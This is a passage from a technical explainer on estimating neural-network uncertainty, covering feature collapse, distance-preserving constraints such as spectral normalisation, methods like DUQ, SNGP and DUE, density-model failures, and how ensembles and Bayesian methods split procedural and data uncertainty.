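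A more direct approach is to take labelled examples that were not used for training, group them by score and measure the average error in each group. A rising curve fitted to these averages then converts a new score into an expected error. If the examples come from the training distribution, few will have high scores, where the estimate matters most, so the curve has to extrapolate there. One can add examples from a different distribution, but a curve fitted to one kind of shift may be wrong for another, because inputs at the same distance can have very different errors.

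## Why can an unfamiliar input look familiar to the network?

A distance score can use only the differences that remain in the network's features. Training a classifier preserves differences that help separate the training classes, but doesn't require the network to preserve others. An input unlike anything in the training data can therefore have the same features as a training example. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this effect feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

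A problem with two input variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, illustrates the cause. Both are drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, and the label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from an occasional random flip. The best possible classifier depends only on $x_1$, so a network can leave $x_2$ out of its features without losing accuracy. If it does, the input $(1, 1000)$ has the same features as $(1, 0)$, even though its second variable is a thousand standard deviations from the data. Any score computed from those features will then make $(1, 1000)$ look familiar.

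Whether that is a mistake depends on what $x_2$ measures, which can't be determined from the training data. A value of 1,000 should raise an alarm if $x_2$ is a medical reading, but the network should ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet.

### Collapse in two dimensions

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) later illustrated this effect in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. They trained a network to separate two round clouds of points in the plane, then passed a grid of unrelated points through it and plotted the features. Without any constraint, the network squeezed the whole plane onto a single line. One grid point, marked with a star, was well away from both clouds in the input plane, but the network mapped it on top of one class. A network with the constraints described below kept the points' relative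 positions.

A Gaussian process on top of the features does not prevent this collapse, even though its variance rises with distance. In deep kernel learning, which trains the network and the Gaussian process together, the training objective can encourage collapse. The objective is a fit term minus a complexity penalty, $\tfrac12\log\det(K+\sigma_n^2 I)$, where $K$ holds the kernel values between training examples. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that the fit term tends to a constant at convergence, so training can then improve the objective only by reducing the penalty.

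With two training examples, signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, the determinant is $1.01^2-k^2$, where $k$ is the kernel value between the examples. The penalty is about 0.01 when their features are far apart ($k$ close to 0) and falls to about −1.95 when their features coincide ($k=1$). The penalty involves only training examples, but a mapping that brings their features closer together can also bring the features of unfamiliar inputs closer to them.

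### Bounding distances from both sides

The usual remedy is to make distances between features track distances between inputs. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of input $x$ and $d$ is a distance between inputs, the *bi-Lipschitz condition* requires

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x,x')$$

for every pair of inputs, with constants $0<L_1<L_2$. The lower bound rules out collapse, because two different inputs can't share the same features. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input, such as faint noise in an image, from moving the features a long way. A network that maps every input to the same point satisfies the upper bound perfectly, so smoothness alone is no protection.

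The strength of the condition's guarantee depends on the ratio of the two constants. Suppose a familiar input lies at distance $r$ from its nearest training example, and an unfamiliar input lies at distance $R$ from its nearest one. In feature space, the familiar input is at most $L_2 r$ from that example, and the unfamiliar input is at least $L_1 R$ from every training example. The unfamiliar input is certain to be farther from the training data in feature space only if $R/r$ exceeds $L_2/L_1$.

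One way to approximate the condition is to add a *gradient penalty*, a loss term that depends on how fast the output changes with the input. In 2020, Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a two-sided penalty, which grows as the squared length of the gradient moves away from 1. A one-sided penalty, which acts only on gradients that are too large, left the network falsely confident in some regions far from the data.

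They acknowledged that they could not fully explain why the two-sided penalty worked. The penalty has no effect on directions at right angles to the gradient. In the example above, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty even though it ignores $x_2$ completely. Their penalty constrains the gradient of a single number, so for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, it leaves 3,071 directions free at each point.

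The penalty also slows training because it requires differentiating through the gradient. One pass over the training data took 103 seconds with the penalty and 27 seconds without it. An ordinary classifier took 21 seconds, and an ensemble of five took 105.

*Spectral normalisation* takes less computation. It relies on residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it: $h_l(x)=x+g_l(x)$. If the correction changes by at most $\alpha$ times the change in the input, with $\alpha<1$, the layer's output changes by between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$ times the change in the input. For a stack of $m$ such layers, these bounds multiply to give $L_1=(1-\alpha)^m$ and $L_2=(1+\alpha)^m$.

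The method limits $\alpha$ by controlling each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After each training step, it estimates this norm by repeated multiplication and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit $c$, scales the matrix down so that the estimate equals $c$. This adds little computation, but the method needs an architecture with residual layers.

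The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For twelve layers and $\alpha=0.1$, the lower and upper constants are about 0.28 and 3.1, a ratio of 11. For $\alpha=0.5$, they are about 0.00024 and 130, a ratio of more than 500,000. At $\alpha=1$ the lower bound disappears, because the limit then allows the correction $g(x)=-x$, which sends every input to zero. In their 2021 experiments, van Amersfoort and colleagues set $c=3$, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, so the theorem's lower bound did not apply.

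The theorem also does not cover some other parts of the network. Batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the features during training, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in a trained network, so van Amersfoort and colleagues had to extend spectral normalisation to cover it. They also acknowledge that the downsampling steps in their network do not satisfy the theorem's condition.

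Liu and colleagues' 2022 paper on distance awareness calls strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable". Networks usually compress a large input into fewer features, so they must lose information. A very tight limit also pushes each layer towards copying its input, which leaves the network little capacity to learn. Reversible networks avoid the compression and can guarantee both bounds, but they need much more memory and are hard to train. Evidence that the less demanding methods prevent collapse therefore has to come from experiments.

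### Three methods built on the idea

**DUQ** (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the 2020 method, gives each class $c$ a centroid $e_c$ and scores an input by its closeness to each one:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|W_c h(x)-e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix for the class, $n$ is the number of coordinates in the centroid, and $\sigma$ is a length scale. Each centroid is a running average of its class's transformed features. Training pulls examples towards the right centroid and away from the others. With $\sigma=0.1$, an input whose squared distance averages 0.01 per coordinate has a closeness of 0.61, and one at 0.04 has a closeness of 0.14. The closeness values, unlike class probabilities, don't have to add up to one, so an input can be far from every class.

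Van Amersfoort and colleagues first trained DUQ on small pictures of clothing and used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary classifier and 0.861 for an ensemble of five. The gradient penalty contributed little, since DUQ scored 0.948 without it. The penalty mattered much more when they trained on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers as the unfamiliar images. Adding it raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. The ordinary classifier scored an AUROC of 0.906, so using centroids improved on it only when combined with the penalty.

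DUQ's score also mixes uncertainty from noise with uncertainty from unfamiliar inputs. When classes overlap, training can place their centroids close together and map an ambiguous input between them, which lowers its closeness to a centroid just as unfamiliarity does. Van Amersfoort and colleagues had no formal way to distinguish the two.

**SNGP** (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer. To avoid computing the full kernel matrix, Liu and colleagues pass the network's features through 1,024 cosine functions with fixed random frequencies and phases. This gives each input a vector of random Fourier features, and the dot product of two inputs' vectors approximates the kernel value between them. The Gaussian process then becomes a linear model with 1,024 weights per class.

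A Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in those weights by centering a Gaussian on their trained values and setting its width from the curvature of the objective there. The variance calculation then needs only a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix per class.

The 2022 version makes predictions less confident as the variance $v$ grows by dividing the output score by $\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}v}$. With two classes, a score of 4 gives a probability of 98% if the variance is zero, but only about 79% if it is 20.

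The 2020 experiments tested each half of SNGP separately, so they reveal more about feature collapse than a comparison of finished methods would. Liu and colleagues reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images and can't be compared directly with AUROC. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images. The ordinary network scored 0.745. Spectral normalisation alone left the score at 0.745, the Gaussian process alone gave 0.746, and both together gave 0.801, above the 0.780 of an ensemble of ten. This is consistent with the idea that a distance-based output needs features that preserve distance. When the datasets were swapped, however, the Gaussian process alone produced much of the improvement, raising the score from 0.835 to 0.887, compared with 0.905 for the full method.

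**DUE** (deterministic uncertainty estimation) replaces the random features with inducing points, a small set of learned points in feature space used in place of the full training data. With $m$ inducing points and $n$ examples, the time for the matrix calculation grows as $m^2n$ instead of $n^3$. Van Amersfoort and colleagues needed only ten points for CIFAR-10, and training took about 3% longer than for an ordinary classifier. In distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, DUE had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.967 for an ensemble of five networks.

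They also reported that two earlier deep kernel methods improved from 0.498 and 0.876 to about 0.96 with the constraint. But the constrained versions used residual networks and the originals did not, so the architecture changed too.

An experiment on medical data came closer to measuring whether the uncertainty tracked actual error. The models had to predict how much each of about 750 infants would benefit from a treatment, and refer the most uncertain cases to an expert. DUE's typical error on the remaining cases was 0.91 when a random 10% were referred and 0.48 when the most uncertain 10% were. For an ensemble of five, the errors were 1.14 and 0.76. In a version with covariate shift, where half the cases went to the expert, referring by uncertainty instead of at random cut DUE's error from 1.63 to 1.05 and the ensemble's from 1.74 to 1.19. Those reductions are similar, about 36% and 32%,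 so part of DUE's lead on the shifted data came from better predictions to begin with.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues favor inducing points over random features. They argue that a model with finitely many weights becomes certain everywhere once it has enough data anywhere. For example, suppose a model has one weight, $y=wx$, with a variance of 1 for $w$ before training and noise variance 1, and every training input is at $x=1$. After $n$ examples, the variance of the prediction at $x=100$ is $10{,}000/(1+n)$. That is about 10 with a thousand examples and 0.01 with a million, although there are still no data near 100. In their one-dimensional test, SNGP's uncertainty in a region without data also became very small when the training set grew from a thousand points to a million, but DUE's did not.

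Liu and colleagues repeated a version of this test in 2022 and found a fault in the inducing-point model. Away from the data, its predictions depended on where its inducing points happened to lie, while the random features behaved much like an exact Gaussian process, apart from some periodic ripples. They acknowledge that newer inducing-point methods may fix the problem.

Three papers report AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The third, from 2024, introduced DDAR, a method described below.

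| Method | DUQ paper | DUE paper | DDAR paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.906 | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.933 (5 networks) | 0.967 (5 networks) | 0.947 (10 networks) |
| DUQ | 0.927 | 0.940 | 0.939 |
| SNGP | – | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| DUE | – | 0.958 | – |
| DDAR | – | – | 0.949 |

The ordinary classifier scored 0.026 higher in the second paper than in the first, but the two papers used different networks and training procedures. DUE's advantage over the ordinary classifier in the second paper is also 0.026. In this test, the main reason to choose these methods over an ensemble is that they need less compute.

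### Is input distance the right thing to preserve?

The usefulness of the bi-Lipschitz condition depends on the distance $d$. Liu and colleagues want a distance that reflects meaning, and argue that the upper bound suppresses meaningless changes in the pixels while the lower bound preserves meaningful ones. But spectral normalisation limits how far weight matrices stretch Euclidean distances, which for an image classifier start as distances between pixel values. A strict lower bound would therefore force the features to change when a photograph shifts by a few pixels, even though its subject is the same.

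Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that a network that must register every change in its input has to represent irrelevant variation, which can make accurate classification harder. The architecture can remove a change that is known in advance to be irrelevant, as convolutional networks do for shifts in position, but for most kinds of variation we don't know in advance which changes are irrelevant.

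Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, also object that small Lipschitz constants themselves cause collapse. They cite a theorem that the outputs of a function with a small upper Lipschitz constant concentrate around their mean when the inputs are Gaussian. This shows that the features shrink, which is not quite the same as collapse. For example, $h(x)=0.2x$ brings all features closer together but leaves every ratio of distances unchanged and loses no information.

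The DDAR method drops the constraint and adds a layer of *prototypes*, which are learned reference vectors in feature space. It measures the cosine similarity between an input's features and each of 64 or 256 prototypes, then passes the transformed similarities to a DUQ-style output. Two added loss terms are meant to keep the prototypes from merging and to stop the network from relying on a single one. DDAR works with any architecture.

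Trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, DDAR scored 0.829, compared with 0.821 for SNGP, 0.777 for DUQ and 0.832 for an ensemble of ten. That is a good result for a single network, but the theory does not rule out collapse. Zhang and colleagues prove only an upper bound on how far the new representation can move, which a constant function would also satisfy. If two inputs have identical features before they are compared with the prototypes, their similarities to the prototypes will also be identical. Any protection against collapse must come from how the added losses change the features during training, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper theoretical understanding of collapse is missing.

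Other methods aim for *informative representations*, which retain more about the input without tying the features to a particular distance. One approach trains a second network to reconstruct the input from the features, which penalises losing information needed for the reconstruction. Contrastive training instead teaches the network to match two altered copies of the same image among copies of other images. The features must then retain what distinguishes individual images, including details that aren't needed to predict the class labels. However, the network may still discard whatever the alterations change. If they change colour, for example, training rewards features that ignore colour.

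A network can retain all the information in an unfamiliar input and still place it at an ordinary Euclidean distance from the training features. For example, the mapping $h(x_1,x_2)=(x_1,\,0.001x_2)$ loses no information, but it sends $(1,1000)$ to $(1,1)$. The Mahalanobis score would still detect this input, because it divides by the tiny variance in the second direction. If the factor were zero instead of 0.001, no score could recover $x_2$. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a reconstruction-based method called MIR did worse than an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 against house numbers (0.912 versus 0.928) and somewhat better with CIFAR-100 as the training set (0.788 versus 0.763).

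An early test on BERT, a pretrained language model, suggests that pretraining on broad data doesn't make special constraints unnecessary, even though it exposes the network to far more variation than a small set of labels does. Liu and colleagues trained BERT to sort chatbot requests into 150 categories and tested whether it could recognise requests outside all of them. The AUROC was 0.897 for the ordinary model, 0.941 with a Gaussian process output and 0.969 with spectral normalisation as well.

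Some failures that look like collapse are caused by the score. For example, Müller and Hein improved the Mahalanobis score on most networks by rescaling the feature vectors, without retraining the networks. The features must therefore already have contained the information needed to detect the extra unfamiliar images. The remaining errors could come from collapse, a poor score or both.

Researchers who train deep kernels from scratch still use the older remedy of residual connections and spectral normalisation. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses them in networks that predict thousands of related quantities at once, such as climate variables. The paper cites feature collapse as a known danger, but uses these techniques mainly to reduce overfitting. Its networks are only about five layers deep and ten units wide, far smaller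 than the pretrained models for which the question is hardest.

### When a density model prefers the wrong images

Unfamiliar inputs can also look familiar to a generative model, which estimates the probability density of the raw inputs instead of using a classifier's features, and has no class labels to encourage it to discard information. Nalisnick and colleagues, in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on images of clothing also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose these two pairs of datasets for their DUQ experiments because they were known to be difficult.

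This failure can occur without any collapse. Suppose that images have 3,072 independent pixel values, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density at an image is a constant minus half its squared distance from zero. Typical images have a squared distance of about 3,072, so the blank image, with every pixel at 0, has a log density about 1,536 higher than theirs. The blank image has the highest density of any image under the correct density, but a sample would almost never look like it because vastly more images lie at the typical distance. Nalisnick and colleagues gave a related explanation for the house numbers, whose pixel values have roughly the same average as those of CIFAR-10 but vary less.

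Comparing two densities can help detect unfamiliar inputs. A likelihood-ratio method from 2019 compares them to separate the contribution of an image's subject from that of its background. Van Amersfoort and colleagues quote an AUROC of 0.994 for this method on telling images of clothing from digits, compared with 0.955 for DUQ. On telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, it scored 0.930, about the same as DUQ. They add that a generative model estimates only how usual an input is, not whether a classifier's prediction for a familiar input is reliable.

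Le Lan and Dinh, in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021), argue that even an exact density would not be enough to identify anomalous inputs, because densities depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. For example, a variable $x$ with a standard Gaussian distribution has a density of 0.40 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3, so 3 looks like the anomaly. If we stretch the interval from −1 to 1 by a factor of 1,000 and shift the rest outwards to make room, the density at 0 falls to 0.0004, while the density at the point that was 3 stays at 0.0044. That point now has the higher density of the two, even though the change of coordinates can be undone exactly and so loses no information.

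The same argument applies to densities in feature space, because each layer of a network describes the data in different coordinates. Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes to compensate exactly. But the layers of a network are nonlinear, so which of two inputs looks more unusual can depend on the layer used, even when the layers contain exactly the same information.

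## What do ensembles and Bayesian networks measure?

Ensembles and Bayesian networks make many predictions for the same input and use the spread of those predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A distance score depends on where the input lies relative to the training data. Ensembles and Bayesian networks differ in what they vary to produce their predictions, and so in what causes the spread.

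### What each method varies

A deep ensemble, which often has five or ten members, varies only the seed. A *bootstrap ensemble* also varies the training data. Each network trains on $n$ examples drawn with replacement from the $n$ available, which repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of the available examples.

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one trained network. It keeps switching off random units at test time, so repeated passes give different outputs. Suppose that dropout acts on the last hidden layer, that unit $j$ normally contributes $a_j$ to the output, and that the network scales up the surviving units to keep the average output the same. With dropout rate $\rho$, the variance over passes is then

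$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\sum_j a_j^2 .$$

Raising the rate from 0.2 to 0.5 quadruples this variance if the weights stay the same. The number of training examples affects the variance only through the weights.

A Bayesian network starts from a prior over the weights. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so practitioners approximate it. The *Laplace approximation*, which SNGP uses for its output layer, fits a Gaussian around one set of trained weights. *Variational inference* searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior.

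*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. After enough rounds, the visited positions are distributed according to the posterior.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Seed | Training data |
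| Bootstrap ensemble | Resampled data, usually also the seed | Original sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Set of active units | Trained weights and dropout rate |
| Laplace approximation | Weights near one optimum | Data, prior and optimum |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Weights across the posterior | Data and prior |

An exact posterior measures something different from retraining. Suppose we estimate an unknown mean from four measurements with noise variance 1, using a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior variance is $1/(4+1)=0.2$. The posterior mean is four fifths of the sample average, so its variance over repeated datasets is $0.8^2/4=0.16$. The remaining 0.04 is the posterior mean's squared bias, averaged over the prior. If the prior is right, the posterior variance therefore includes data uncertainty and some bias. It doesn't include procedural uncertainty, because exact inference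 involves no random training.

### Why one dataset is not enough

As the number of networks in a deep ensemble grows, the variance of their predictions approaches $\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat f_{D,\gamma}(x)\mid D)$, the variance over seeds for a fixed dataset $D$. The average of this variance over datasets is the procedural term. The data term depends on differences between datasets, so it can't be estimated by adding more networks trained on $D$.

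The spread also describes one network, while users of an ensemble normally rely on the average of its members. Huang and colleagues give the variance of an average of $m$ networks:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \text{data variance} + \frac{1}{m}\,\text{procedural variance}.$$

In the four-network example, the variance was 0.0025 from data and 0.01 from procedure. With the same variances, an average of ten networks would have a variance of 0.0035, but the spread between its members would still be about 0.01. This spread reflects the procedural variance, which averaging reduces to 0.001, and leaves out the data variance, which averaging doesn't reduce.

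### Retraining hundreds of networks

Jiménez and colleagues checked these claims against a reference distribution, the spread of predictions from networks retrained on many datasets with many seeds. In their synthetic task, most inputs lie towards the right of the interval from 0 to 1, and the labels follow

$$y = \sin\!\Big(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\Big)+\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)=x^4 .$$

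The sine completes more than seven cycles between $x=0$ and $x=0.4$, where there is almost no noise. Farther right, the curve is simple but the noise is large. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets, trained ten networks on each, and repeated this with 50, 100 and 500 training points.

New taxi records can't be sampled on demand, so the taxi experiment used 1,206,737 existing trips, split into 100 disjoint subsets of 12,067. Training five networks on each subset gave 500 networks. The reference distribution therefore describes networks trained on about 12,000 trips, not on the full dataset. The methods under test also received only 1% of the trips.

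The table shows each method's average epistemic variance. The taxi variances are in squared units of log duration.

| Method | Synthetic, 100 points | Synthetic, 500 points | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
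| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

With 100 synthetic points, the deep ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference average of 0.041. The data term that the ensemble misses is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Jiménez and colleagues report that procedural uncertainty was the larger part of the reference at almost every input. Even if procedural uncertainty made up only half of the average, the ensemble's variance would be about a third of it. Training length may have contributed, since the reference networks trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) and the ensembles for 50, 250 or 500.

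The taxi results fit the theory better. Jiménez and colleagues report the gap between each method's variance and both the total reference variance and its procedural part. For the deep ensemble, these gaps were 0.0046 and 0.0013. Adding them to the ensemble's variance of 0.0083 gives a total of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 is procedural, and the other methods' figures give the same two values. The remaining 0.0033 is data variance. The ensemble's variance was therefore about 86% of the procedural variance but only 64% of the total.

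Even the 0.0033 may be too high. Averaging over five seeds leaves a fifth of the procedural variance, here about 0.002, which counts as variation between datasets unless it is subtracted.

The paper gives two different rates for how often the ensemble's estimate was too low. According to the text, it was below the reference for about 80% of test trips. According to a figure caption, 30% of points fall below the diagonal. If the reference variance is on the vertical axis, as the text states, those points are trips where the ensemble's estimate was too high, so the caption implies an underestimate for 70% of trips. The latest version still contains both statements.

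The ensemble's spread of 0.0083 underestimates the variance of a single network, whose reference value is 0.0129. But it is about twice the variance of an average of ten such networks, which would be about $0.0033+0.0096/10\approx 0.0043$.

The bootstrap ensemble's spread should have included both terms, because each member trained on a different resample containing 60% of the available data. On the taxi data, however, it was smaller than the procedural term alone. Jiménez and colleagues point out that resampling can't produce examples missing from the original sample and is only approximate when data are limited, but this doesn't explain why the spread was no larger than a deep ensemble's.

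Jiménez and colleagues also say that all the methods fall systematically below the reference, but their averages contradict this. Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo exceeded it in all three columns, by a factor of about 100 at most. They attribute the high Bayesian estimates with little data to a failure to learn the underlying function. The settings may also matter. The Laplace runs used a noise value of 2 on the synthetic data and 0.1 on the taxi data, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the posterior only if it runs for long enough.

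### The bootstrap as a justification for ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, agree that deep ensembles capture only training randomness, but argue that this is usually the larger part of epistemic uncertainty. Their target is the mutual information between the label and the weights of a Bayesian model. They show that with $n$ training examples and two classes it is approximately

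$$I \approx \frac{v}{2p(1-p)},$$

in natural units (nats), where $p$ is the true probability of the first class and $v$ is the variance of its estimate over repeated datasets. Since $v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so does the mutual information.

Because $v$ is an ordinary sampling variance, a bootstrap can estimate it. Jain and Bates give each training example a random weight, retrain the network and repeat. Their weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes every weight positive, so no example disappears entirely. They prove that the mutual information computed from the retrained networks approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. The estimate then splits into two parts. Writing $p_{b,s}$ for the class probabilities from resample $b$ and seed $s$,

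$$I_{\text{boot}} = \underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{b,s}\,p_{b,s}\big)-\mathbb{E}_b H\big(\mathbb{E}_s\,p_{b,s}\big)}_{\text{resampling}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\Big[H\big(\mathbb{E}_s\,p_{b,s}\big)-\mathbb{E}_s H\big(p_{b,s}\big)\Big]}_{\text{seeds}} .$$

The second part is the mutual information within an ensemble whose members are all trained on the same resample, averaged over resamples. A deep ensemble measures the same mutual information, but its members are trained on the original data.

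Jain and Bates measured both parts on four tasks. They trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fine-tuned a small language model to sort news articles, and trained a small classifier on pretrained features of 900 skin-lesion images. The first two columns of figures below are slopes of fitted lines, so they compare typical sizes. The last column is the rank correlation between the deep ensemble's estimate and the seed part.

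| Task | Resampling relative to seeds | Deep ensemble relative to seeds | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed part was larger than the resampling part on every task, and the deep ensemble came close to the seed part in both size and ranking. The true difference between the seed and resampling parts may be even larger. As in the taxi study, averages over a few seeds keep some seed noise, which inflates the resampling part. This adds roughly 0.1 to the first ratio with ten seeds per resample, and roughly 0.25 with the four seeds used for ImageNet.

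The measurements support the claim about sizes better than the theorem supports the claim that ensembles approximate Bayesian uncertainty. The theorem assumes that the data determine a single best set of weights, at least for large samples. If training always found those weights, every seed would give the same network, and all the mutual information would come from resampling. The proof therefore covers the resampling part, which deep ensembles omit, while the experiments show that the seed part dominates in practice. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions of a correct model and identifiable weights can look "tenuous" for deep networks.

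A smaller experiment by Jain and Bates also suggests that seeds matter. They took a single network trained on handwritten digits and, instead of retraining it on each resample, used influence functions, which approximate how the weights would change if some examples counted for more. The resulting uncertainty estimates were about ten times smaller than those from Monte Carlo dropout. Jain and Bates suspect this is because using a single trained network leaves out the variation between seeds.

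They conclude that training a larger ensemble may be more useful than collecting more data. A larger ensemble reduces the procedural error of the average prediction. But more data can reduce both parts, as it did in the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, so the choice depends on the resources each requires.

### Removing the procedural part

Huang and colleagues try to cancel the procedural variation instead of averaging it out, using a theory of very wide networks. As a network's width grows, training changes its output almost as if the network were a linear model. Let $s(x)$ be the output of the untrained network. After full training on inputs $X$ with labels $y$, the prediction is

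$$\hat f(x) = s(x) + K(x,X)\,\big(K(X,X)+\lambda n I\big)^{-1}\big(y-s(X)\big).$$

Here $K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*, which determines how a correction at one input affects the output at another, and $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength. Under the theory's assumptions, the seed affects the prediction only through $s$.

The *procedural-noise-correcting predictor* uses a second network, trained from the same initial weights on the same inputs, but with every label replaced by the average output of untrained networks, usually zero. Subtracting the second network's output from the first network's removes $s$.

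Suppose a network has one training example, with label 1, and training changes its output at the test input by 0.6 times the change at the training input. If the untrained network outputs 0.2 at the training input and 0.5 at the test input, its trained prediction at the test input is $0.5+0.6\times(1-0.2)=0.98$. A second network with the same untrained outputs but a training label of 0 predicts $0.5+0.6\times(0-0.2)=0.38$, so the difference is 0.60. With another seed, the untrained outputs might be 0.4 and −0.3. The two predictions are then 0.06 and −0.54, which also differ by 0.60. The average difference over an infinitely large ensemble would be the same.

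Huang and colleagues tested the method on data from a known function, a sum of sines with very little noise. They varied the number of inputs from 2 to 16 and the number of examples from 128 to 1,024. The squared errors below are for eight inputs and 1,024 examples.

| Predictor | Networks trained | Mean squared error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble of two | 2 | 5.9 |
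| Ensemble of five | 5 | 3.8 |
| Corrected predictor | 2 | 2.0 |

These errors roughly fit the formula for the variance of an average. If the error is a constant plus a procedural part divided by $m$, the results for one and five networks imply an error of 5.6 for two networks and 2.6 for infinitely many. On this fit, about 70% of the single network's error was procedural.

Once procedural uncertainty is gone, any remaining variation between datasets is data uncertainty. Huang and colleagues estimate it in two ways. *Batching* splits the data into two or more parts and trains a corrected predictor on each. The *cheap bootstrap* trains one on the full data and at least one more on a resample. Both use a $t$ distribution to account for the small number of repetitions, so four trained networks are enough for a confidence interval, though it can be wide.

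Huang and colleagues rebuilt the intervals on 100 fresh datasets and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. Nominal 95% intervals contained it 95% to 99% of the time with batching and 97% to 100% with the cheap bootstrap. With Monte Carlo dropout, the rate ranged from 86% to 99% and reached 95% in only half of the 16 settings. With 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, the dropout intervals were about twice as wide as those from batching but contained the true value 87% of the time instead of 95%. The width of the dropout intervals also depended heavily on the dropout rate.

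However, the conditions favoured the method. Each hidden layer had 32 units per training example, or 32,768 units for 1,024 examples. The test input was always at the centre of the training range, so the results don't measure coverage far from the data. The intervals are also meant to cover the prediction that the method would reach with unlimited data, which may differ from the truth if the model is biased.

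### Spread that shrinks as networks grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that larger networks can have lower estimates of epistemic uncertainty than smaller ones. This is surprising because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. They varied the width of fully connected networks with two hidden layers and the number of training images, and computed the mutual information from ensembles of ten networks and from Monte Carlo dropout. On handwritten digits, the estimate fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on few images had low estimates where they had expected a peak. The larger networks were also somewhat more accurate, so a loss of accuracy doesn't explain the result.

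In ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, a common type of image classifier, the uncertainty estimate fell with more data, as expected, once there were at least a thousand training images. With fewer images, it rose as more were added. Wrongly classified images also had about the same estimates as correctly classified ones when data was limited, so the estimate did not help identify errors.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports a similar collapse in larger image models and reproduces it deliberately by building an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If single networks have a procedural variance of 0.01 and each member averages ten of them, the formula for averages gives a variance between members of only 0.001, although the training data are the same. A large network may behave like such an average internally, so the paper proposes extracting smaller networks from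 it and measuring their disagreement.

Ensembles may still measure procedural uncertainty well despite the collapse. Neal and colleagues, whose variance split appeared earlier, found that the variance of predictions can fall as networks become wider. If wide networks reach similar functions from every seed, a small spread is the correct procedural estimate. But it doesn't show that the networks have enough data. With few images, training on a different sample might well have changed the predictions a great deal, and an ensemble trained on one sample can't measure that change.

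Training length is another possible factor. Fellaji and Pennerath trained their fully connected networks for a fixed number of epochs, so networks given fewer images also received fewer weight updates. They do not determine what causes the hole.

### Objections to mutual information

Even with perfect samples of plausible networks, one still needs a number to measure their disagreement. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that such a number should have and show that mutual information lacks some of them.

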